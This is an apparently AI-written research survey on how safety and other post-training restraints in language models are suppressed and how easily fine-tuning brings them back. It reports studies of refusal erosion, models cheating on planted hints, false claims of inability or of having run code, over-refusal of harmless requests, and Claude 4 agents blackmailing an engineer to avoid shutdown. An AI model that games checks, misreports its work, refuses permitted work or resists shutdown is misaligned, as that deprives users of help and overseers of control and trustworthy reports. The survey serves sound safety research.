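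Shallow alignment offers a partial explanation. The starting models had learned to refuse in the first words of a reply. Reasoning training replaces those words with something like "Okay, so I need to figure out", so a refusal has to come hundreds of tokens later, where none appeared in the training examples. Yong and Bach do not give this explanation, but their remedy is consistent with it. They added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to s1.1's 1,000 training examples and retrained the 7-billion-parameter version from the start. It then refused more than 95% of harmful prompts and did as well on math and science as before. About 37% of its safe replies still contained an excuse, but the model then refused.

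Thinking before answering does much less harm by itself. Latif and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, using the same weights. Switching it on raised harmful answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points, and the difference for the largest of the four models was within the noise. Qwen3's developers built it for both modes, so its safety training may have covered reasoning as well. In Olmo 3, the reasoning branch gave harmful help in 7.6% of cases after all its training, compared with 3.9% for the standard assistant. The researchers warn that the two branches also differ in data and objectives, so reasoning may not be the cause.

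The effect of RL is less clear. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that RL on problems with checkable answers improves reasoning without degrading safety. But two of the models in which Yong and Bach found the problem had been trained to reason only with RL. The Olmo 3 experiments that applied RL directly to the base model suggest that the reward makes a large difference. The rate of harmful help on SORRY-Bench was 39.0% before RL. It was 10.3% after RL on instruction following, 35.1% after RL on math, and 55.7% after RL on general tasks.

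In *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, Wang sums up this line of work by arguing that later training masks a model's safety rather than erasing it. The evidence on harmless training mostly supports that view. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to repair a model, but it doesn't much help people who rely on the model before it is repaired.

### False claims of inability

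In some refusals, the model claims that it can't do something. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes requests that a model cannot fulfill from those that it should not. False claims of inability mostly seem to have more direct sources than missing demonstrations, although a model that had never seen itself do a task might plausibly conclude that it couldn't.

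Refusals often use stock wording. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Gemma's chat model opened 96.7% of its replies to harmful requests with "I am unable", although it was usually able to answer them. Arditi and colleagues showed how closely this wording is tied to refusing. When they added the refusal direction to a model's activations, it declined to explain machine learning in one sentence, a request it had just answered. It wrote that it was "unable to provide information" on the subject because doing so would be unethical, although its knowledge had not changed.

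A model can also present a policy as an inability. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a conversation in which a user pressed a model for a judgment about its provider, and the model replied that it had no basis for one. The user suspected a rule against criticizing the company. A single conversation can't confirm that, and the model's account of its own workings is weak evidence either way.

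Other claims were once true. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes replies in which ChatGPT says it can't browse the web or run code. These replies stopped the task, and students who received them were less likely to come back. The claims may well have been accurate for a version without tools. They become false when the developer adds a browser and the model keeps repeating them because it learned them from old demonstrations or from web pages that quote older chatbots.

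Public post-training datasets contain demonstrations of inability that models can learn from. von Recum and colleagues drew more than 8,600 labeled instances from such datasets, using categories that cover both "cannot" and "should not". Base models can also produce such claims, as Pythia did. Missing examples alone would not make a model say "I don't have browsing capabilities". The data may lack examples that correct the claim, in which a user asks for today's news and the model opens the browser. On this account, the false claim is trained avoidance whose original reason no longer applies, and the missing examples explain only why it persists.

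The claims about length are harder to judge. Some models declined to write 8,192 words and said that this exceeded their capacity. The lack of long demonstrations in training could have made a long answer improbable and left a stock excuse as the most likely response.

Models also make the opposite mistake and claim to have done things they can't do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found conversations in which the assistant presented invented output as the result of running code, claimed to have visited a link, or confirmed that it had set a reminder. Here a coverage gap is the better explanation, because demonstrations can show a model admitting to only a few of the many things it has no tool for, and in the remaining cases it falls back on sounding helpful. A model's claims that it can't do a task, or that it has done one, are therefore unreliable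 evidence of what it can do.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Mistaken refusals are a problem for harmless requests that look harmful. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process (a running program) because the request resembles one about killing people. Safety training doesn't have to make a model refuse at random, since base and chat models each refused only 3% of harmless requests in the comparison by Kissane and colleagues.

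Safety training can make false refusals much more common. The two safety-trained reasoning models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, up from 1.6% before the training. The same models still missed some harmful goals when they had to infer them, so their training had apparently taught them to react more to how a request looks than to what it would lead to. The model that refused 36.4% was trained on STAR-1, the dataset from which Yong and Bach took their 50 repair examples, so there is reason to check any such repair for false refusals.

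Missing demonstrations are a good explanation for these refusals. "Refuse requests that would cause harm" and "refuse requests that mention killing, drugs or weapons" lead to the same response on most of a typical safety dataset. Only contrast examples, in which a harmless request that looks harmful gets a proper answer, distinguish the two rules, and they are often scarce. CoCoNot, a public dataset used in *Refusal Tokens* (2024), has about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples. A model trained on such data is able to answer harmless requests that look harmful but has rarely seen it done, and the most similar examples in the data all show a refusal. This meets the conditions for restraint by omission, even though the developers deliberately taught the model to refuse.

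The form of the examples may add to the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined a sample from a public safety dataset and found that most refusals decline first and then give a reason. A model that learns this order refuses before it has written anything about the request, so it has to rely mostly on surface features.

Some of the information needed to do better may be available inside the model. Cao and colleagues tested probes on harmless requests that had been written to look harmful. The probes flagged 47% to 83% of these requests just before the answer begins, but only 1% to 6% at the end of the request. However, the probes at the end of the request also missed 49% to 73% of the harmful requests in that test, so the models may not separate the two kinds of request very well at either point.

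In agents, a false refusal can end a task before it starts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined agents before and after training meant to protect them against malicious instructions. The share of their first actions that were valid fell from 97–98% to 23–54%, although the agents had not yet read any outside text that could contain an attack. Their attack detection rate also fell, from 82.7% to between 26.7% and 37.4%. The study attributes this to shortcuts based on keywords. Contrast examples might help here too, but an agent that can no longer take a valid first step has probably lost more than the ability to tell safe requests from dangerous ones.

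## Measuring how easily a behavior returns

Ten safety examples restored refusal in models that had lost it, 666 long answers removed most of a length limit, and 78 work sessions raised an agent's score by more than half. These numbers count different things, and a small number alone doesn't show that the behavior was already in the model.

### What each unit leaves out

Examples vary widely in length. LIMI's sessions average 42,400 tokens, while a short chat answer may have fifty. Counting tokens corrects for length but ignores repetition, and Chen and colleagues trained on their 666 examples four times. Counting gradient steps (updates to the weights) accounts for repetition, but one step may average over a single example or a hundred, and how far it moves the weights depends on the learning rate. The number of parameters changed measures how much room an update has, but not how hard the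 update was to find. For example, it took a full course of RL to find the values of the 13 parameters that raised a model's math score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert all of these into bits. Their measure, task complexity, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. A task T consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The score of a program P is its average over those inputs. For a target score δ,

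C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

C(T_δ) applies to programs that run without a model. A program that solved 90% of grade-school math problems this way would need to contain enough English and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. C(T_δ | θ) applies to programs that can use a model with weights θ, and those weights don't count toward the program's length.

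Such a program might fine-tune the model on examples stored inside it, add stored weights to the model, or put a stored prompt in front of every question. Stored weights usually take 16 bits each. Text takes less space because the program can use the model to decompress it. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 bits if the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and about 152 bits if it gave every token 0.9. This is the SFT loss again, measured in bits, so demonstrations close to what the model would have written anyway take few bits to store.

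When restraint comes from omission, the useful part of a demonstration may contain very little information. If a model gives a 1% probability to continuing past its usual stopping point, an example of continuing provides under 7 bits at that point. Nearly all the other bits in a long article encode its content. Task complexity doesn't separate the two within a given dataset, so 6,000 long articles count as a lot of information even if the model has little to learn from them. The decoding rule that got 15,651-word stories out of an unchanged model was probably a far shorter program with much the same effect.

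### Kilobytes to adapt a model

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of grade-school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, and at least 2,832 of those bits were the Python script. A 151-kilobyte program, about the size of an ordinary image file, raised it to 78.4%. Much larger programs did not raise the score substantially further.

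The results for other tasks were similar. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The models needed longer programs to follow formatting instructions, such as writing only in lowercase, and reached their best scores with about 1.25 megabytes.

The smaller pretrained Olmo reached 67.6% on the math problems, while a network with the same design but random weights never got above 1.1%, whatever the program. Programs of this size therefore do not teach a network mathematics, so most of what the adapted model uses must come from pretraining.

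Post-training then made much shorter programs sufficient for the same performance. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo needed a 5-million-bit program to reach its best math score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference, so the required length fell by a factor of roughly 500. For SmolLM3, it fell from 50 billion bits, by a factor of about 5 million. The SmolLM3 figure may overstate the effect of post-training, because 50 billion bits is about what it takes to store all of the model's weights. The best program the researchers found was therefore close to a full replacement of the model, and a shorter one may well exist.

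Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so every figure this method gives is an upper bound. The figures also leave out the work of finding the program, so an adapter trained on 395,000 math problems is measured only by its size. Both models' post-training included data for the math and formatting tests, so part of the reduction may come from practice on the test material.

None of these tasks involved a behavior that post-training had left out or discouraged. The results show that post-training makes the behavior it demonstrates easier to reach, but they do not measure how many bits it would take to recover a behavior it suppressed.

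### Why a count needs a control

Suppose a model almost never writes in verse, but training it on 50 examples is enough to make it answer in verse 80% of the time. To judge whether it already had the ability and lacked only the habit, we need to know how many examples a comparable model without the ability would need. Suppose a second model, pretrained on the same text with all the poetry removed, needs 5,000 examples to reach 80%. The first model needed a hundredth as many, which is strong evidence that it had kept most of what verse requires.

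If the second model had needed 60 examples, the first model's count of 50 would mean very little. Verse would be easy to learn, and the first model might have lost it completely and relearned it from scratch. We therefore can't tell from the count of 50 alone whether the first model had lost the ability.

The models should start from similar rates, because a model that already writes verse 40% of the time has less far to go. They should also be compared at more than one point in training. After 5,000 examples both models write verse equally often, so a researcher who looked only then would conclude that their history made no difference.

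Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a quantity with a similar purpose, the information a model contains about a task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

This measure compares the program length needed with the model to the length needed without it. The paper could not estimate the difference, because that would require a short program that does the task without the model. For a suppressed behavior, a better measure would be the program length given a model that never had the behavior, minus the length given the suppressed model. Even that would need care, because the two lengths would be known only as upper bounds, and subtracting one upper bound from another does not bound the true difference.

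Few studies of large models have a proper control, because pretraining a second model without the behavior costs too much. In the LIMO experiment, an older model with weaker pretraining served as a rough substitute, and it learned much less from the same 817 solutions. Actual controls come from studies of very small models.

### Wrappers

Much of the field's vocabulary for this question comes from *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024). They argued that fine-tuning tends to add a "wrapper", a small, localized change that transforms an ability's output, and rarely removes the ability itself.

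Their main experiments used small networks that count letters. They first trained a network to count mostly the letter *a*, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one, and it seems to have done roughly that. When the network had seen very little counting of *b* before fine-tuning and the learning rate was low, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back its original answers.

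Jain and colleagues also introduced reverse fine-tuning, which trains the model again on its original task and measures how fast it recovers. Networks that already had some practice at counting *b* recovered the counting of *a* within 100 to 1,000 training steps. Networks with little such practice, where the evidence for wrappers was clearest, needed about 3,000. The control, a network that had learned to count *b* but never *a*, needed 4,500 and succeeded only with the higher learning rate. So in the clearest case of a wrapper, the hidden ability reduced the number of steps by about a third, far less than the hundredfold reduction in the invented example.

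In a second experiment, closer to language models, the researchers trained small models to write children's stories with features such as foreshadowing or a plot twist, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. For the fine-tuning, they filtered out stories with twists, in some cases also making a further change such as randomization. They then trained the models to write twists again, and did the same with a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. A classifier estimated the share of stories with a twist.

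| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering, lower learning rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering and randomization, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and randomization, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

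Filtering alone, which suppresses a behavior by omitting examples of it, left twists common, so it hardly makes sense to measure how fast they return. The fair comparison is between the control and the models that had randomization as well as filtering, because all of them start with twists at 12%. (The control had never seen a twist, so the 12% may be mostly classifier error.) At the lower learning rate, the suppressed model reached in 300 steps the level that the control reached in 3,000. The control had caught up by the end.

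These percentages are noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. If so, the gap between 44% and 31% after 30 steps is only two stories. The loss curves are better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the suppressed models reached a lower loss on stories with twists than the control ever did.

The experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can leave an ability largely intact, but weaker evidence that relearning the ability always takes much less training than learning it from scratch. Jain and colleagues also worked with tiny models, single features and fine-tuning that was short compared with pretraining. Modern post-training can involve tens of billions of tokens, and that much training may produce more than a thin wrapper around the model's original abilities.

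### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why pretrained behavior should come back quickly. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data and ask what happens when it has to compress several datasets together. One is large and stands for pretraining (D₁), one is much smaller and stands for post-training (D₂), and one is smaller still and stands for later fine-tuning (D₃). Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, let k = |D₁| / |D₂| and let l = |D₃| / |D₂|. Their theorem then states that

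dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the later fine-tuning data grows, the fit to the post-training data changes about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Olmo 3 had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the post-training of the whole family used about 45 billion, which makes k about 130. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the weaker spring stretches more. They call the property elasticity.

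The proof needs strong assumptions: all tokens are zeros or ones, the datasets are independent, and the probabilities in all three follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues name the last of these as the theory's main limitation. A larger gap is that the theorem's model fits all the datasets at once, while a real model trains on them in order, so the latest examples can have far more influence than their share of the data would suggest. The paper also describes a rise in γ as deterioration, although by its own formula γ rises when compression improves. The theorem is better taken as a picture of what might be happening than as a prediction of how fast a behavior returns.

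The claim therefore depends mostly on the experiments. In one set, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during SFT and collected its responses at each. They then trained earlier versions on later responses and later versions on earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though the margin was sometimes tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the loss was lower because the earlier responses were more predictable in themselves.

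In the other set of experiments, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favorable movie reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started out better but fell faster and ended up worse than models with less. The decline slowed after the first drop, which was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

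The toy model with a short and a long answer is enough to explain a fast initial drop, because a response that training has made rare produces a large update when it does appear. But the toy model doesn't predict that the curves cross. A model with more positive training should pass through the states of the other models on its way down, and shouldn't overtake them. If the crossing is robust, it needs another explanation, and elasticity is one candidate.

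The result is hard to interpret as a pull back toward pretraining, for two reasons. First, Ji and colleagues also found the effect when they reversed the order and trained on negative examples first, so it is not specific to alignment. Second, in tests by Guo and colleagues, extra refusal training made refusal somewhat more durable. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because Guo and colleagues used harmless data in the later training, while Ji and colleagues used examples of the opposite behavior. But they leave it unclear whether more safety training makes the trained behavior easier or harder to undo.

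### Two faults, suppressed and retrained

The most thorough recent measurements come from He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They built model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known fault so that researchers can test remedies on them. They then suppressed the faults, trained the models further and measured how much of each fault returned.

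One model organism, made from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong option, such as a note that a senior researcher had confirmed answer E. The exploit rate is the share of questions that the model gets right without the hint but answers with the hinted option when the hint is there. Training on 2,000 examples, 80% of them with hints, raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3%.

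To suppress the cheating, the researchers used 1,000 new questions with hints and three main methods. SFT trained the model on correct reasoning and the right answer. GRPO, a common RL method, had the model try each question several times and rewarded right answers over planted ones. The new method, PEARL, combines GRPO with the idea behind the recovery examples for shallow alignment. It cuts off a response in which the organism cheats at a random point and has the model continue from there. The reward depends only on how the continuation ends, so the model practices recovering from a cheating answer it has already started. For comparison, the researchers also used SFT alone to teach recovery from the same kind of cut-off responses.

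| Suppression method | Exploit rate after suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| SFT on recovery | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The cheating examples test reactivation, the return of a suppressed behavior when further training shows it again. The unrelated examples, math and coding problems with worked reasoning, test wash-out, in which harmless training erodes a trained behavior. Wash-out roughly doubled the exploit rate for every method tested, but from a low level. Reactivation was much stronger, and most of it came between 500 and 2,000 examples, or about 4 to 16 gradient steps at 128 examples per step.

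Training on the recovery examples with SFT did not improve durability, which is a little surprising because similar examples had made refusals much more robust. PEARL's advantage seems to come from combining awkward starting points with RL.

GPT-OSS-20B already cheated on 26.1% of the questions before anyone trained it to. After PEARL suppressed the cheating, retraining on 2,000 examples of cheating still left the rate below that baseline. After suppression with SFT, the same retraining raised the rate above the baseline, so only the SFT result can fairly be described as the behavior coming back.

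PEARL's advantage did not hold on the smaller Qwen3-4B. After 500 cheating examples, the SFT and PEARL models both cheated about 7.5% of the time, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated much less. He and colleagues suggest that SFT does well when its data can target the exact cue that triggers the fault. That can't be the whole explanation, because the data targeted the same cue in GPT-OSS-20B, where SFT's effect lasted less well. GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B, which still cheated on 74.8% of the questions and had lost about half of its accuracy on questions without hints. Oddly, training on the unrelated reasoning examples then lowered its exploit rate to 5.2%, so harmless training can evidently remove a fault as well as bring it back.

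### What the control changes

The other organism has no specific trigger. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to ordinary questions. One reply suggested expired medications to a bored user. Across eight open-ended questions, a judge model rated 29.5% of its answers as misaligned. Because there was no trigger to target, the researchers used 500 general safety examples to suppress the harmful behavior, then trained the models on insecure code again.

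These results appear to include a real control. The row labeled "Base" must be the original model learning the fault for the first time, because the organism would not start at 1.45%. In this comparison, GRPO and PEARL both followed a short round of SFT.

| Model | Misaligned answers before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught the fault | 1.45% | 13.31% | 19.11% | 26.52% |
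| Suppressed with SFT | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 14.82% |
| Suppressed with GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 5.52% | 6.28% |
| Suppressed with PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.42% | 1.67% |

(The 18,000 examples are the same 6,000 shown three times.)

He and colleagues call the SFT suppression fragile, and it is more fragile than PEARL's. But the first 2,000 examples increased the fault by only 3.4 percentage points in the model suppressed with SFT, compared with 11.9 in the control, which had never had the fault. If SFT had merely hidden the fault, it should have grown faster in the suppressed model than in the control.

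The most likely reason is that the 500 safety examples, which the control was not trained on, protect a model whether or not it once had the fault. A better control would be the original model trained on the safety examples and then on insecure code. Without that control, we can't tell whether the earlier organism training had any lasting effect. Even so, the rise from 3.83% to 7.21% is clearly not evidence that the fault was merely hidden.

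Training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples did not bring back the broad fault either, and its rate in the model suppressed with SFT fell from 3.62% to 0.88%. On 48 other questions, suppression with PEARL again lasted best under retraining on insecure code. After 18,000 examples, the fault's rate was 2.0% with PEARL and 10.4% with SFT. The rates varied with the judge model, but PEARL stayed well ahead.

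Some of PEARL's lead over GRPO comes from the setup. PEARL generates up to three times as many responses per question, and GRPO did better here without the preliminary SFT. Without that step and with the number of responses matched, GRPO ended at 1.50% and PEARL at 0.12%. The difference is still clear, but both figures are low.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of elasticity, in which the size of a dataset determines how strongly a model retains what it learned from it. SFT, GRPO and PEARL all used the same 500 prompts, but their models ended at 14.82%, 6.28% and 1.67%, so the training method mattered a great deal.

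These numbers can't be assumed to apply to restraint by omission, however. Fine-tuning introduced these faults with a few thousand examples each, although the model already did some of the cheating. A behavior that appeared throughout the pretraining text may be much more deeply ingrained. The suppression was also different. It was trained avoidance, in which the models saw correct answers, or received rewards for them, in the situations where they used to misbehave. PEARL shows that such avoidance can last. Nobody has run the same comparison on a behavior that is rare only because the demonstrations left it out.

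### The amounts side by side

The table gathers the main amounts reported for the kinds of restraint covered so far.

| Restraint | Study | Starting model | Further training | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Bai and colleagues | Base model | 6,000 long answers among 180,000 ordinary ones | Length score on the longest requests: 0 to 80.3 |
| Length | Chen and colleagues | Assistant | 666 examples, four passes | Average length score: 48.9 to 70.4 |
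| Reasoning | Ye and colleagues | Assistant | 817 long solutions | AIME score: 16.5% to 57.1% |
| Reasoning | Muennighoff and colleagues | Assistant | 1,000 long solutions | AIME score: 26.7% to 50% |
| Autonomy | Xiao and colleagues | Assistant with agent training | 78 sessions, 3.3 million tokens | AgencyBench score: 45.1% to 73.5% |
| Refusal | Cao and colleagues | Assistant | 1,600 harmless examples, LoRA | Harmful compliance: 0.7% to 34.0–59.0% |
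| Refusal | Guo and colleagues | Assistant | 100 harmless examples, all weights | Harmful compliance: 6.2% to 75.4% |

Removing the restraint on autonomy took the fewest examples, but that doesn't make it the easiest to remove, because its 78 sessions probably contain more text than the 1,600 harmless examples in the refusal study. The scores on the right also use different scales, so a 20-point gain on a length score can't be converted into a gain in competition math.

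The rows also describe different processes. The new examples for length, reasoning and autonomy showed the missing behavior, so those rows measure something closer to reactivation. The two refusal rows measure wash-out, because their examples were harmless and showed no compliance with harmful requests. If anything, this makes the refusal results more striking.

Hardly any row has a control, and even the older model that serves as LIMO's control differs from the newer one in much more than its exposure to mathematics. The amounts are also upper bounds, because most of these studies set out to show that a small dataset was enough and didn't look for the smallest one that would work.

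### How much depends on the settings

The result in a single row can change with the details of training. For example, the 100 examples in the last row did no such damage when training used LoRA. He and colleagues repeated their retraining at learning rates four times lower and five times higher, and the ranking of methods mostly stayed the same. But at the highest rate, 2,000 cheating examples undid much of the suppression for every method, and PEARL lost its lead on that task.

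Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report the most systematic check in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four small assistants on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings each. After each of five passes through the data, they measured safety on 1,840 unsafe requests from four sources.

The share of harmful answers generally rose during the first one or two training passes and then fell. By the end, the two larger models, each with 8 billion parameters, were about as safe as they had been at the start, so a study that stopped after one pass could find damage where a longer one would find almost none. The choice of test also mattered, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on math problems looked safer than the original on one set of requests and less safe on another.

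Some of the apparent harm came from grading errors. Training on multiple-choice science questions seemed to raise the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's rate of harmful answers from 27.0% to 48.7%. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model often answered safety questions with a single letter, and that the judge model marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Training on math problems lowered the same model's rate of harmful answers to 8.5%.

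Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing the training settings that best teach the model its task, as someone with a practical purpose would, and measuring safety with those settings. They also advise checking that the model's answers are still coherent. Following this advice would reverse few of the results in the table, but it might make some of them smaller. For instance, a developer who noticed how much general knowledge Llama lost in the 100-example run would probably have picked other settings.

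## Telling a learned value from a copied pattern

The number of examples needed to undo a restraint does not show what the restraint was. A model that declines to blackmail someone may have a general disposition against coercion, or it may have copied how similar situations ended in its training data. The two would look the same on the training examples.

Researchers can test for a learned value in two ways. They can put the model in situations unlike its training examples and see whether the restraint still appears (generalization), or train the model on something else and see whether the restraint survives (persistence). Only generalization is part of the definition of a learned value, so it takes some argument to show that persistence matters.

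### What Claude 4's safety training left out

When acting as agents in fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the data meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use. The researchers argue that, in an agent's role, the model took its prompt for the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included plenty of science fiction about AIs that misbehave.

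Several findings support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Misconduct fell when the researchers first trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, although the stories did not target blackmail. When they added tool definitions and more varied instructions to their harmlessness RL, behavior in the agent scenarios improved faster, even though the tools were never useful for the request.

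Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether some other part of training had encouraged the misconduct. They rejected this partly because alignment kept improving during RL. But that RL used only environments that target harmlessness, so the improvement is weak evidence about what training on coding and other skills might have done.

To supply the missing examples, the researchers generated dilemmas much like the test scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined the unethical option. Training on these had surprisingly little effect. They then instructed the model to think carefully about ethics as it answered, and trained it on the answers with the instructions removed. These answers included more reasoning about why the unethical option was wrong.

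| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misconduct in three test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, scaled up | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the best evidence of generalization. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it in a chat, whereas in the test the model itself has something to lose and can act. The similar dilemmas are nearly the same as the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. We therefore can't conclude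 much from a low score without knowing how similar the training data was to the test.

It is less clear that the reasons themselves caused the drop in misconduct. When the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. But rewriting an answer can change its judgment, tone and level of detail as well as its reasons. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would have to delete them and leave the rest of each answer unchanged.

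### Two values from the same examples

Demonstrations often fit several values equally well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two specifications (documents describing how a model should behave) that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The reason was affordability in one and American culture in the other. For each specification, they trained a copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents discussing it, then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese.

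The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Testing the models only on cheese would not have revealed this difference. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents and cheese chats together, so the chats contributed to the result, but they didn't determine how far the preference would extend or in which direction.

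Li and colleagues then applied the method, called model spec midtraining, to the kind of scenario in which Claude 4 had blackmailed people. They used 41 million tokens of documents, followed by single-turn conversations that demonstrated the specification.

| Model | No alignment training | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
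| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are rates of misconduct. The test's format was new to the models, which had never practiced as agents in this training, but its subject was not entirely new. The specification discussed fear of termination and the idea that ends justify means, both central to the scenarios. With many more demonstrations, up to 80,000, the version of Qwen3 trained on demonstrations with reasoning caught up, and both approaches brought misconduct so close to zero that the test could no longer distinguish between them.

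The same study gives some evidence against the idea that only reasons generalize. Li and colleagues extended a five-rule specification with either explanations or more detailed subrules, keeping the length the same. Both extensions reduced misconduct, but explanations reduced one fault more, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. For Qwen2.5, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. Still, a model that behaves well in a new situation may just have had a rule that covered it.

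### A formatting habit that passes the test

Generalization can also happen far too easily. De la Fuente and Conmy designed their boxed-answer experiment as a small version of *Teaching Claude Why*. When the training responses included a sentence about always boxing the final answer, the habit spread from math to nearly all other questions. It still spread when the sentence appeared in different places in the response, and when the researchers excluded the boxed answer from the loss, so that no example directly trained the model to produce the box.

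The neutral sentence had a large effect even though it didn't mention boxes, and the other filler sentences the researchers tried also at least doubled the rate of boxing outside math. So the result isn't fully explained by a model staying consistent after writing that it always boxes its answers. The effect of these sentences also can't come from explaining why boxes are good, because they don't explain that.

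The model's habit of boxing answers extends to cases unlike the training examples and fits the reason the model gives, so the definition would count it as a value. That seems wrong. I would expect a value to appear only where its reasons apply, but this model also boxes gift advice, where its reason for boxing doesn't apply.

Google DeepMind found a similar fault when it tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash "appropriate agency". The training examples showed the model asking for clarification when a request was vague, and each was reasonable by itself. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". It would have passed a test made up only of new but equally vague requests, so a test must include clear requests to expose the copied pattern.

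De la Fuente and Conmy's experiment on animal welfare included that kind of check. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on advice that gave weight to animal suffering, and another on the same recommendations justified by ordinary practical reasons instead of concern for animals. On 200 new prompts, the first copy expressed more concern for animals than the second. When asked to set up an automated build for a software project, the first copy gave a normal technical answer. This experiment comes closer to isolating reasons than the rewriting at Anthropic did, though a judge that scores expressed concern will give a model some credit for repeating phrases it has learned.

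Explicit reasons strengthened an unwanted trait in the same way. One model was trained on answers that argued for its own continued operation. When it played a university help-desk assistant, it recommended keeping itself available during a system migration, although the user had asked several times for a short incident note.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn a user's values or copy surface patterns. They showed models 5 to 40 choices by a user who consistently preferred, for example, formal language combined with avoiding harm over informal language combined with justice. They then swapped the pairings and asked whether the user would choose informal language with avoiding harm or formal language with justice. Across nine models, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

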